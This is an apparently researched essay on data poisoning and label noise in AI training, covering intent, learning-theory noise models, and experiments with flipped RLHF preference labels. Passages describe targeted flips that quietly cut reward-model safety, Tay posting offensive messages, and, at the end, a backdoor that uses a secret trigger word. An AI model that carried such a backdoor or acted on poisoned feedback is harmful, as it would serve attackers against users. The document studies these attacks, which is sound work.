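A labeller who is tricked into entering an adversary's labels, unlike one who knowingly takes a bribe to do so, hasn't poisoned the data. For example, an adversary might send fake revised guidelines that the labeller follows in good faith. The labels are still poisoned, because the adversary chose them, but investigators who find them under someone's account can't assume that person is the attacker.

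### Users who coordinate false feedback

The best-documented cases of deliberately false labels come from users. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to confuse Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". At least four large attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

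The spammers' reports meet every part of the definition, whether or not the attempt worked. The reports were labels that could shift the classifier, and the spammers knew the labels were false and wanted the filter to let more of their email through.

Bursztein's other example of data poisoning is less clear. In 2017 a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Their target was CNN, and a store can rank apps by average rating without training a model. If no model was going to learn from the ratings, the campaign was dishonest but wasn't data poisoning.

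Annotators who coordinate their labels aren't necessarily poisoning the data. Suppose thousands of ChatGPT users agree to give a thumbs-up to every blunt answer because they prefer blunt answers. They are trying to change the model, and they may mislead the developer about what most users want. But the developer asked for their opinions and they gave them honestly, so this is closer to lobbying than to poisoning. It would become poisoning if the users praised answers they disliked or invented accounts to multiply their votes.

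Tay is the most famous case and one of the least clear. Microsoft released the chatbot, which was supposed to learn from people, on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) quotes the company's description of a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability.

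It is uncertain how much Tay learned from them. Some of the worst tweets reportedly came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, which doesn't train a chatbot. The Hacker News also reports that Tay came up with other offensive replies itself, and that Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw. According to a MITRE case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces, the users' messages skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then used such language with people who had done nothing to prompt it.

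If MITRE's account is right, Tay is a case of data poisoning by users who meant to deface the bot. If Tay was mostly repeating what users told it to say, the episode belongs in the same category as the CNN ratings. Either way, some of the people involved probably wanted a funny screenshot and didn't think about training, so they wouldn't count as poisoners under the test, even if the organisers did.

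### Should intent matter at all?

These verdicts depend heavily on intent, as is usual in security research. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes an adversary "intentionally manipulating" training data. The main argument for considering intent is that a developer can expect to end confusion by rewriting a confusing guideline, while a saboteur who is blocked may come back with a new account and a better method. "Poisoning" is also an accusation, and an annotator can lose their job over it.

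An annotator's motive matters even though it doesn't change the effect of a single label. If two annotators pick the worse response to the same prompt, one by mistake and one out of malice, training on either label pushes the model in the same direction by the same amount. But whoever trains the model still needs to know why the label was wrong, just as a homeowner needs to know whether a fire was caused by arson or bad wiring. Malicious annotators also tend to choose which labels to get wrong, so over many labels their effect on the model may be very different from that of annotators who make mistakes.

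A second view is that any harmful corruption of training data is poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It describes data poisoning as the introduction of harmful or corrupted data during training, and one of the three scenarios it tests has no malicious actor. In that scenario, a company wants a language model to edit news articles and asks for politically balanced training data, but the articles it collects lean to one side on some issues.

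To imitate this, the researchers had an AI model answer questions about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. They mixed up to 100 of these slanted answers into sets of 5,000 training examples, or at most 2% of each set. The rest were harmless passages from books. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant political bias.

This is good evidence that harm doesn't require malice. The company in the scenario means well, and its readers still get slanted articles. The harm view also spares the developer from having to read anyone's mind, because it's possible to measure a model's bias without knowing who caused it. (The researchers made the slanted answers on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often well-meaning companies end up with such data.)

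Nearly every large dataset contains errors, and many of them do a little harm. If that is enough to count as poisoning, almost every dataset is poisoned and the word stops being useful. Supporters of the harm view could set a threshold, such as a measurable loss of accuracy, but then the same 50 wrong labels might be poison in a set of 500 but not in a set of 500,000. The harm view also implies that a saboteur whose labels the developer discarded poisoned nothing. It seems better to call harmful accidents harmful, and to fix them as urgently as poisoning, than to stretch the word to cover them.

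On a third view, the "adversary" isn't really a person. It is a device for working out the worst that could happen. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows how this looks in mathematics. There is a clean training set, D. The adversary adds *m* examples, each with an input and a label, and these form a second set, Dₚ. The training procedure, A, learns from both sets together and produces the model

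A(D ∪ Dₚ)

The adversary constructs Dₚ to achieve some objective, which is a function of that model. The function might measure the model's errors on everyone's data, or only on data about one group of people. The definition therefore describes the adversary only by a budget, *m*, and a function, and does not include a motive such as a grudge or a bribe.

This approach is useful to system designers. If a training procedure can withstand any 50 wrong labels, the designer doesn't have to find out whether they came from slips, random clicks or sabotage. Bursztein similarly advises designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

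The formal definition is less helpful after the fact. Knowing the most damage that 50 wrong labels could have done doesn't tell the developer who found them what happened. The definition also still depends partly on intent. Almost any set of wrong labels is ideal for some objective if the objective can be invented afterwards, so one could write down a function for which a tired student's mistakes are the perfect attack. To exclude the student, the definition has to require that somebody had the objective first and chose the labels to serve it. The word "constructs" adds that requirement, and it means much the same as "intends".

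The usual view is the most useful of the three for judging a particular set of bad labels, although it will leave some cases undecided for lack of evidence.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly and think they are right to. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add hidden links to corrupted data so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). A source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

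The project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and states the project's aim explicitly: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore notes that it's unclear how many sites will take part, or whether AI companies will filter the data out. But an attempt to do damage is enough, so Poison Fountain is data poisoning, whether or not its members are right about the threat.

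Others have defended such protests as civil disobedience. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three academics at Monash University, argues that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice. If AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright or working conditions, poisoning their data may be justified. The article cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience helps to stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition. It also describes older examples of workplace sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls. Thomson had earlier made a similar case for artists, calling data poisoning an innovative answer to a violation of their moral rights.

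These are arguments that poisoning can be justified, which is a different matter from whether it is poisoning. A person who kills in self-defence has still killed someone. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay that is sceptical about poisoning as resistance, points out that one common definition doesn't mention motive at all. The Monash academics accept the label too, and want readers to stop assuming that everyone who earns it is a criminal. (They stretch it in one respect. They define poisoning as deliberate but count jokes on Reddit as an example, and most people who joke on Reddit aren't trying to do anything to a language model.)

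The justification also has problems. The Monash academics concede that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may hurt the people the protest was meant to protect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, likewise warns of collateral damage. Wilkowski doubts that such protests achieve much, because the tools artists use to protect individual images are fairly easy to get around and don't make AI less useful in general.

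Rawls thought that civil disobedience had to be public, since its purpose is to appeal to the conscience of the majority. A rater who secretly picks the worst answers makes no such appeal, and has usually agreed to label honestly in return for pay. This conduct is closer to the salt in the sugar bowl than to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's arrest, which the Monash article also invokes. Workers with no union and no savings may feel that covert sabotage is their only means of protest. That might excuse some of them, but it wouldn't change what they had done to the data.

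## Why the same number of wrong labels can do different damage

An annotator's intent helps decide whether bad labels count as poisoning, but the damage they do depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what computers can learn from examples, describes patterns of error in "noise models". None of these models includes a motive, although two of the best known are called "malicious" and "nasty".

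### One hundred errors in two places

Suppose annotators sort 1,000 customer messages into complaints and non-complaints, and 150 of the messages are sarcastic complaints, such as "Great, another delay". A classifier trained on these labels can recognise sarcasm, and it gives each kind of message the label annotators gave it most often.

If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong at random, about 15 of the errors will fall in the sarcastic group, and rarely fewer than 8 or more than 22. About 135 of the group's 150 labels will still be right, so the classifier learns that sarcastic messages are complaints. The error rate is about the same among the other 850 messages, so the classifier learns the right answers there too.

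Now suppose all 100 errors are in the sarcastic group. This makes 67% of its labels wrong, so the classifier learns that sarcastic messages are not complaints and misclassifies all 150. The same would happen with 76 errors, since that is a majority of the group. Both versions have 10% of their labels wrong, but the classifier gets 15% of messages wrong in this one and none in the other.

An ordinary accuracy test can even make the worse classifier look better. Suppose the developer tests each classifier on another 1,000 messages with the same pattern of wrong labels as its training data. The classifier trained on random errors is always right, but it disagrees with the 100 wrong labels, so it scores 90%. The classifier trained on concentrated errors agrees with the 100 wrong labels and disagrees only with the 50 correct ones in the sarcastic group, so it scores 95%, although its true accuracy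 is 85%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) distinguishes between error measured against the truth and error measured against the corrupted labels. Choosing the rule that fits the labels best is optimal when error is measured against the corrupted labels, but not when it is measured against the truth.

Real training doesn't always follow this pattern. A classifier that memorised every message would repeat the 100 errors wherever they were, and one that couldn't recognise sarcasm might not learn a separate rule for sarcastic messages. For language models, researchers have had to measure the damage by experiment.

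### Why evenly spread errors cancel out

The random errors did no harm because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones in every group. This also works when careful annotators would disagree among themselves. Let *p* be the probability that a careful annotator calls a certain kind of message a complaint, and suppose that 10% of labels then flip at random. The recorded label is "complaint" if the annotator chose it and it didn't flip, or if the annotator chose the other label and it did. The probability of that is

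0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

This equals 1/2 exactly when *p* does, and is above 1/2 whenever *p* is. A 90% majority shrinks to 82% and a 55% majority shrinks to 54%, but both remain majorities.

Randomly flipped labels make the reward model less confident but don't change how it ranks responses. The reward model described earlier gave response A an 88% chance of winning because A scored two points more than B. If 10% of preference labels flip at random, A wins only about 80% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model that fits those records perfectly will put A about 1.4 points ahead. The largest possible lead is now about 2.2 points, because even a response that everybody prefers loses a tenth of its recorded comparisons.

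Angluin and Laird (1988) proved a general version of this result in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. In their model, now called random classification noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, regardless of the example or the other labels. They showed that, given enough examples, a learner can still learn at any error rate below 1/2, the rate at which labels contain no information.

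Their example is a customs official learning to spot smugglers. The official searches every traveller for a while, records who was smuggling, and then settles on a rule based on appearance and behaviour. The rule may be wrong about at most 20% of travellers, and the official wants to be 98% sure that the training period will produce such a rule. This standard, called "probably approximately correct" learning, comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that neither guarantee can be absolute, because a learner may never see the rarest cases and may be unlucky in the examples it does get. The share of cases the learner is allowed to get wrong, here 20%, is written as ε.

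Angluin and Laird's official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. To see why this works, call the labels' error rate η. A perfect rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at rate η. A rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at the rate

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

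When η is below 1/2, the last term is positive, so a bad rule fits the labels worse than the perfect rule does. With enough examples, the difference will be detectable.

If the official is choosing among 1,000 possible rules, about 55 travellers are enough when every label is right. Under Angluin and Laird's formula, the number rises to about 900 when 10% of labels are wrong and to about 14,400 when 40% are. The formula gives a cautious estimate, and Laird later tightened it. The official doesn't need to know the error rate beforehand, and can estimate it from how often the best rule disagrees with the labels.

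Random clicking can fit this model well. Someone who clicks at random between two answers is wrong half the time, so if random clickers supply 20% of the labels, about 10% of all labels will be wrong. Someone who always clicks A has the same effect if the software shuffles the order of the responses. In both cases, the model fits only if the clickers' tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks. If they all work on the same small group of items, the errors will be concentrated there, although with random clicks the correct answer would still get a slight majority on average if the group had any honest labels.

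### When some examples attract more errors

An average error rate below 1/2 isn't enough if the rate varies from one kind of example to another. Angluin and Laird show this with a small example, restated here in terms of complaints. Suppose there are two kinds of message, both complaints. One kind makes up 90% of messages, and annotators mislabel it 48% of the time. The other makes up 10%, and they mislabel it 60% of the time.

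Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong and so don't match the true rule, that both kinds are complaints. Fewer labels, 47.2%, don't match the false rule that only the common kind are complaints. A learner that looks for the best fit will choose the false rule, however many examples it gets, because most labels for the rare kind are wrong.

In the "malicious misclassification" model of Sloan (1989, *Computational Learning Theory*), an adversary may give any label to a randomly selected share η of the examples. Even though the adversary knows everything about the learner and has unlimited computing power, a learner can tolerate any η below 1/2.

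An adversary who can't choose their tasks is in much the same position as a source of random errors, because chance gives them about the same share of every kind of example. With access to 10% of the labels, they can make about 10% of the sarcastic group wrong, but not 67%. They can leave the labels in other groups correct, but that only helps the learner.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Valiant proposed a harsher model, malicious noise, in 1985. Errors again occur at random, but the adversary then replaces the whole example, including its label, with anything it likes. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* gives an "occasionally faulty teacher" and unreliable communication equipment as possible sources of such errors. The paper assumes an adversary because real errors can be too unpredictable for any milder assumption to be safe.

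Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any learning problem, the rate of malicious noise must be below

ε / (1 + ε)

if a learner that always gives the same answer to the same item is to keep its own error rate below ε. For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%. No amount of data or computing power raises it.

The proof relies on two different truths producing the same data. Suppose that 1,000 genuine messages include 100 sarcastic ones, all correctly labelled "complaint". The adversary adds 100 sarcastic messages labelled "not a complaint", which make up 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 examples. The learner now has 100 sarcastic messages with each label. It would have exactly the same data if sarcastic messages weren't complaints and the adversary had added 100 labelled "complaint". The learner can therefore only guess which label is correct, and a wrong guess means errors on 10% of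 genuine messages.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) describes a stronger adversary, which sees the entire dataset before choosing which examples to replace. In the same set of 1,000 messages, it needs only to reverse the labels on 50 of the 100 sarcastic ones. That also leaves the learner with an even split, but with only 5% of the data corrupted. Each reversal removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, whereas the malicious adversary in the previous example could only add wrong ones. Bshouty and colleagues proved that a learner that always gives the same answer to the same item can't guarantee an error rate below 2η against nasty noise.

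The nasty adversary in this example only changed labels, so the same limit applies to nasty classification noise, a restricted model in which the adversary picks the examples but can alter only their labels. The complaints example at the start of this section shows where the factor of two comes from. With 100 wrong labels, the largest group in which an adversary can make the majority of labels wrong has 199 messages, 100 labeled wrongly and 99 correctly. That is almost 20% of the 1,000 messages, or almost twice the share of labels that are wrong.

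The table compares the models for a learner that always gives the same answer to the same item.

| Noise model | Who decides where errors fall? | What can change? | Tolerable rate | Rate for a 10% target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Labels | Below 1/2 | Below 50% |
| Malicious misclassification | Chance, but the adversary picks the labels | Labels | Below 1/2 | Below 50% |
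| Malicious noise | Chance, but the adversary picks the replacements | Examples and labels | Below ε/(1 + ε) | About 9.1% |
| Nasty classification noise | The adversary | Labels | About ε/2 | About 5% |
| Nasty noise | The adversary | Examples and labels | About ε/2 | About 5% |

### Which model fits an annotator

Malicious noise and nasty noise both let the adversary control examples, which an ordinary rater can't do, so they describe chatbot users who write their own prompts better than they describe raters. For someone who controls only labels, either Sloan's model or nasty classification noise fits, depending on how much the person influences which items they label.

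An annotator who receives a random 100 of the 1,000 messages will get about 15 sarcastic ones. Even if the annotator mislabels all 15, most of the sarcastic messages in the dataset will still have correct labels. To make most of a group's labels wrong, an annotator would need to label more than half the group. Several annotators working together could do this if they labeled most of the group between them. One annotator could do it alone if the project sent all sarcastic messages, or all messages in a certain language, to the same specialist.

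Letting people choose their tasks moves a project towards the nasty model. On the OpenAI project that Cox described, contractors see the prompt only after they have picked a task, which limits how well they can target a topic. If they could read each prompt and skip the ones they didn't want, a saboteur could save their false labels for one topic, though they would still need a large share of the labels on it.

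### Recent comparisons of the models

Since 2024, several papers have worked out how much these differences matter. Much of this work concerns efficient algorithms, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Angluin and Laird had already shown that picking the best-fitting rule, though a good strategy in theory, can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple kinds of rule.

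In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much an adversary gains by choosing which examples to corrupt (nasty noise) rather than corrupting a random subset (malicious noise). They noted that research on both models is closely related to data poisoning. The adversary's gain depends on whether the learner must work for any mix of examples. If it must, the two models are essentially equivalent, because an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at some rate can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, though with more mistakes. For instance, at a noise rate of 5%, an error rate of about 5.3% becomes about 10%.

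If the mix of examples is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, say 1,000, there is a learning problem in which an efficient algorithm withstands malicious noise at a certain rate, but nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every efficient algorithm below 51% accuracy. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Blanc and colleagues built these problems for the proof, so the problems are poor evidence about ordinary labelling projects. But they show that very few errors can ruin learning if a few examples contain information that the learner can't get elsewhere.

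The gap narrows to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictions. If such an algorithm is given the same message labeled once as a complaint and once as a non-complaint, the two labels cancel out. This is a natural way to handle noise, but it discards the information that at least one of the labels is wrong.

Control over examples used to look like a bigger advantage for an adversary than it does now. Researchers had efficient algorithms for many problems where only the labels were corrupted, but struggled to extend those algorithms to corrupted examples. Many of the algorithms fit a curve to the data, and a single example far from all the others can distort the curve without limit. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) solves this by repeatedly removing extreme examples before fitting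 the curve. For a wide range of problems, this method matches the best guarantees known for wrong labels alone. It requires the developer to know roughly what clean examples look like. If the adversary can add as many examples as there are genuine ones, some of these problems become far harder.

A learner can also reduce its errors by randomising its answers. Suppose the classifier calls sarcastic messages complaints one-third of the time, because one-third of their labels say so. It then errs on about 100 of the 150 messages, whereas following the majority label would make it err on all of them. Blanc showed that randomised answers can halve the worst-case error rate under nasty classification noise, from 2η to η. They also halve it under malicious noise, which raises the tolerable noise rate for a 10% target error from 9.1% to about 16.7%. Servedio's survey gives this limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε),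 where ε is the target error. Under full nasty noise the improvement is smaller, from 2η to 1.5η, unless the learner has trustworthy unlabelled examples to compare with the corrupted ones.

Hedging makes a classifier less accurate if the errors are random. A classifier that copied the proportions of the labels in this crude way would get about 10% of all messages wrong after 100 random errors, while one that followed the majority would get none wrong. Blanc's algorithms are more sophisticated, but Blanc also proved that no single algorithm can be optimal against both malicious noise and nasty classification noise. A developer who wants the best possible protection therefore has to decide which pattern of errors to expect.

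Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared adversaries who see the dataset before corrupting it with those who must commit to a plan beforehand, such as "label sarcastic complaints as non-complaints". They found that seeing the data gives the adversary little extra power in principle, even when it can change only labels. A learner can cancel the advantage by collecting more data and training on a random part of it. Their proof requires an enormous amount of data, which grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, but they suggest that practitioners try the method anyway. They also conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little protection against such adversaries.

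### Careless habits and clumsy sabotage

An annotator's bad habit can produce the same wrong labels as a plan made in advance. Annotators who skim for keywords may see "great" in "Great, another delay" and conclude that the customer is happy. If they do this with two-thirds of the sarcastic messages and label everything else correctly, they produce the harmful version of the 1,000-message example. The classifier then gets every sarcastic complaint wrong, even though nobody poisoned the data.

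Collecting more labels for each message can reduce scattered errors, but it may make errors that most annotators share more common. Suppose three annotators label every message and the majority decides. If each of them makes mistakes independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if each has a two-thirds chance of misreading a sarcastic message, the majority is wrong on about 74% of those messages.

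Sabotage can be nearly harmless. A saboteur who reverses the labels on 100 randomly assigned messages has poisoned the data, because the aim was to damage the model, but a classifier that follows the majority of labels still learns the right answers. Cox's contractor may therefore have been right to doubt that the sabotage made much difference, depending on whether the other raters were judging similar responses and whether their errors were scattered.

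The damage also depends on how much honest annotators agree. In a group of 100 messages that all have the correct label, a saboteur must reverse 51 labels to change the majority. If careful annotators split 55 to 45, reversing 6 is enough. Overturning such a close majority often does less harm, though, because many careful people would have accepted the other answer.

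## What experiments show about random and chosen errors in preference labels

Experiments on language models mostly fit the theory. Reward models keep most of their accuracy until about a third of preference labels are wrong at random, but someone who chooses the errors can change a particular behaviour by reversing 5% of the labels, and sometimes 0.5%. In almost all of these experiments, researchers create the errors with "flips", swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the pairs in an existing dataset.

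### The same number of flips, random and chosen

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, made the most direct comparison. They trained reward models from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 preference pairs from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Before training, they flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, picking them at random in some runs and picking labels that were especially important for teaching the model about safety in others.

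They tested the results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.1% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
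| 5%, random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5%, chosen | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Flipping about 500 chosen preference labels hurt safety far more than flipping 5,000 random ones. The chosen flips left chat scores roughly unchanged, so a developer who checked only general quality would not have noticed the drop in safety.

Shi and colleagues describe the effect of random flips as minimal, but at a 5% flip rate both models lost about five points on chat. Some of that loss may be chance, since the chat scores at lower flip rates differ from the baseline by up to three points, mostly upwards. The similar drop in both models suggests that it isn't all chance.

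Chosen flips can also do general damage. Shi and colleagues tried a second way of choosing labels, from a 2024 paper by Pathmanathan and colleagues. Flipping 5% of the labels this way cut the safety scores to 78% and 81%, and the chat scores to 58% and 54%, little better than guessing.

These figures give a rough idea of what one bad annotator could do. Suppose an annotator labels a randomly assigned 5% of the data. If they always pick the worse response, the result should resemble the random 5% row in the table, even though the errors are deliberate. If they click at random, about half their labels will be right, so the result should resemble random flips at 2.5%. At that rate, neither model lost more than about one point on either score. To match the results in the "chosen" rows, the annotator would need to know which labels in the whole dataset matter most and be able to change them.

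One person also rarely supplies 5% of the labels on a large project. If ten thousand raters each label the same amount, each supplies 0.01% of the labels, and 50 of them together supply 0.5%.

### How many random errors a reward model tolerates

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped far more labels. They used four public datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and PKU-SafeRLHF) and four starting models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each reward model agreed with the labels on pairs it hadn't trained on, and also tested it on RewardBench. They conclude that flipping labels has no effect on performance until 30–40% of them are flipped.

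"No effect" understates the damage from flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%, the smallest share. That loss is bigger than it sounds because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the model's best accuracy was 70%, for instance, it would have fallen to about 55%, losing 15 of the 20 points that separated it from guessing. A model with the same best accuracy that kept 94% of it would have lost only about four points.

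In theory, random flips shouldn't reverse a reward model's rankings until they reach 50%. One likely reason why performance falls earlier is that some labels were wrong to begin with. If 20% were, flipping 30% at random would correct some of them and spoil others, and the new error rate would be

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

A finite dataset makes this worse, because noisier labels take more examples to learn from.

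As the theory predicts, the flips mainly made the reward models less confident, moving their estimates of the probability that the better response would win towards 50%. With 30% of labels flipped, response A's two-point lead over B in the earlier example would shrink to about 0.6 points.

Lower confidence can make a reward model better calibrated. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the original model was overconfident. But lower confidence also means a smaller difference between two responses' scores, and an accuracy test can't detect this because it counts only which response scores higher. Reinforcement learning balances the scores against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so smaller differences could weaken the language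 model's training even if the reward model's accuracy looks fine. Shen and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with a method that resists noise. They used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and tried to provoke the resulting models into giving harmful answers. On HarmBench, one of three safety tests, Qwen answered safely 72.7% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 74.5% with the resistant one. LLaMA answered safely 95.3% and 96.5% of the time, respectively. The noise therefore probably made the models trained with the ordinary reward model somewhat less safe, though the comparison is between two training methods,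 not between clean and noisy labels.

### Flipping a different kind of label

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, randomly flipped 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. For example, a label might record that A beats B by more than C beats D. The researchers never flipped the underlying preferences, A over B and C over D, so the experiment did not test how a model performs when half of its preference labels are wrong.

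Researchers used a variant of DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback. As more labels were flipped, its answers beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO less often, as judged by a larger reward model. Its accuracy at telling better responses from worse ones fell slightly under one way of sampling the comparisons and rose slightly under the other. The model could still learn which responses were better with half the labels flipped, because each pair still had its original preference. Flipping half of ordinary preference labels at random would remove all information about which responses were better.

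In a second test, Chittepu and colleagues made errors more likely when the two preferences were about equally strong, which is more like human error. If the two preferences differ in strength by Δ, the probability of a correct label was

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

where a larger τ means more errors. As τ rose from 1 to 16, win rates held steady or improved slightly, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to annotator noise. However, a difference of 2 gives the correct label 88% of the time when τ is 1 and only 53% of the time when τ is 16, which is close to a coin toss. If nearly random labels do as well as fairly good ones, the test may simply be insensitive to these labels. It is weak evidence that a model can shrug off wrong ones.

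### How noisy public datasets already are

Before flipping any labels, Pan and colleagues estimated what share of the labels in five public datasets were already wrong. Their estimates were 47.8% for Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit users' votes, and 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimates were lower for UltraFeedback (6.1%), HelpSteer (3.6%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%), which people and AI models labelled together.

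Pan and colleagues counted a label as "noisy" if Cleanlab flagged it. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples, and flags the label if the model predicts a different one with enough confidence. Pan and colleagues don't report having people recheck the flagged labels, so the 39% is a rate of disagreement between a model and the annotators.

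In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the rate of random label error can't be as high as 39%. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on that part, and the model's choices matched 73% of the labels on new pairs. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of them.

The error estimate for HH-RLHF is probably too high because Pan and colleagues' method evaluates responses one at a time. Their 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two harmful replies hasn't called it good, so a program that checks that reply alone may flag the label as an error even though the comparison was right.

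Honest disagreement probably inflates it too. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in HH-RLHF pairs tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, which makes for closer calls. They also cite earlier work in which annotators agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Even if every comparison had a right answer, 27% disagreement wouldn't mean that 27% of labels were wrong. Two annotators who each err independently at a rate *e* disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

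2*e*(1 − *e*)

This equals 27% when *e* is about 16%. If some comparisons have no right answer, the true error rate is lower still.

The 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF isn't directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues' labels for it recorded whether the harm in a response exceeded a certain severity, which is probably easier to predict than which of two replies someone preferred. A low figure also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If annotators, or the AI models that helped them, all make the same mistake, Cleanlab's model can learn that mistake and won't flag it.

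HH-RLHF may still be noisier than most preference datasets. When Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, the confidence of reward models trained on HH-RLHF fell faster than that of models trained on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's original labels contain more noise. Even so, it would be inaccurate to say that 39% of its labels are wrong, and even less accurate to call the dataset poisoned.

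### Early experiments with chosen errors

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack in which the attacker could change labels but not prompts or responses. The attacker wanted a chatbot to give longer answers, which could cost users more where companies charge by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a 330,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used that model to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning.

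The chatbot's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its answers were longer than the clean version's for 73% of test prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

The paper also reports a "random" attack, in which the researchers flipped labels picked at random from those they had already screened as useful for the attack, so the flips don't represent careless labelling. This attack was less effective than the more precise one at its goal of lengthening answers, which grew to only 74 tokens. But it had a worse side effect, as the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%. The result doesn't show what random flips across the whole dataset would have done.

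Rando and Tramèr gave more control to their imagined attacker, who both writes the prompts and judges the replies, as annotators did in the Anthropic project that produced HH-RLHF. The attacker adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as better. The aim is a chatbot that complies with any harmful request containing the word and refuses harmful requests without it.

To simulate this, they altered between 0.5% and 10% of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to reduce the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 73% to 43%, so it favoured the harmful reply more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall.

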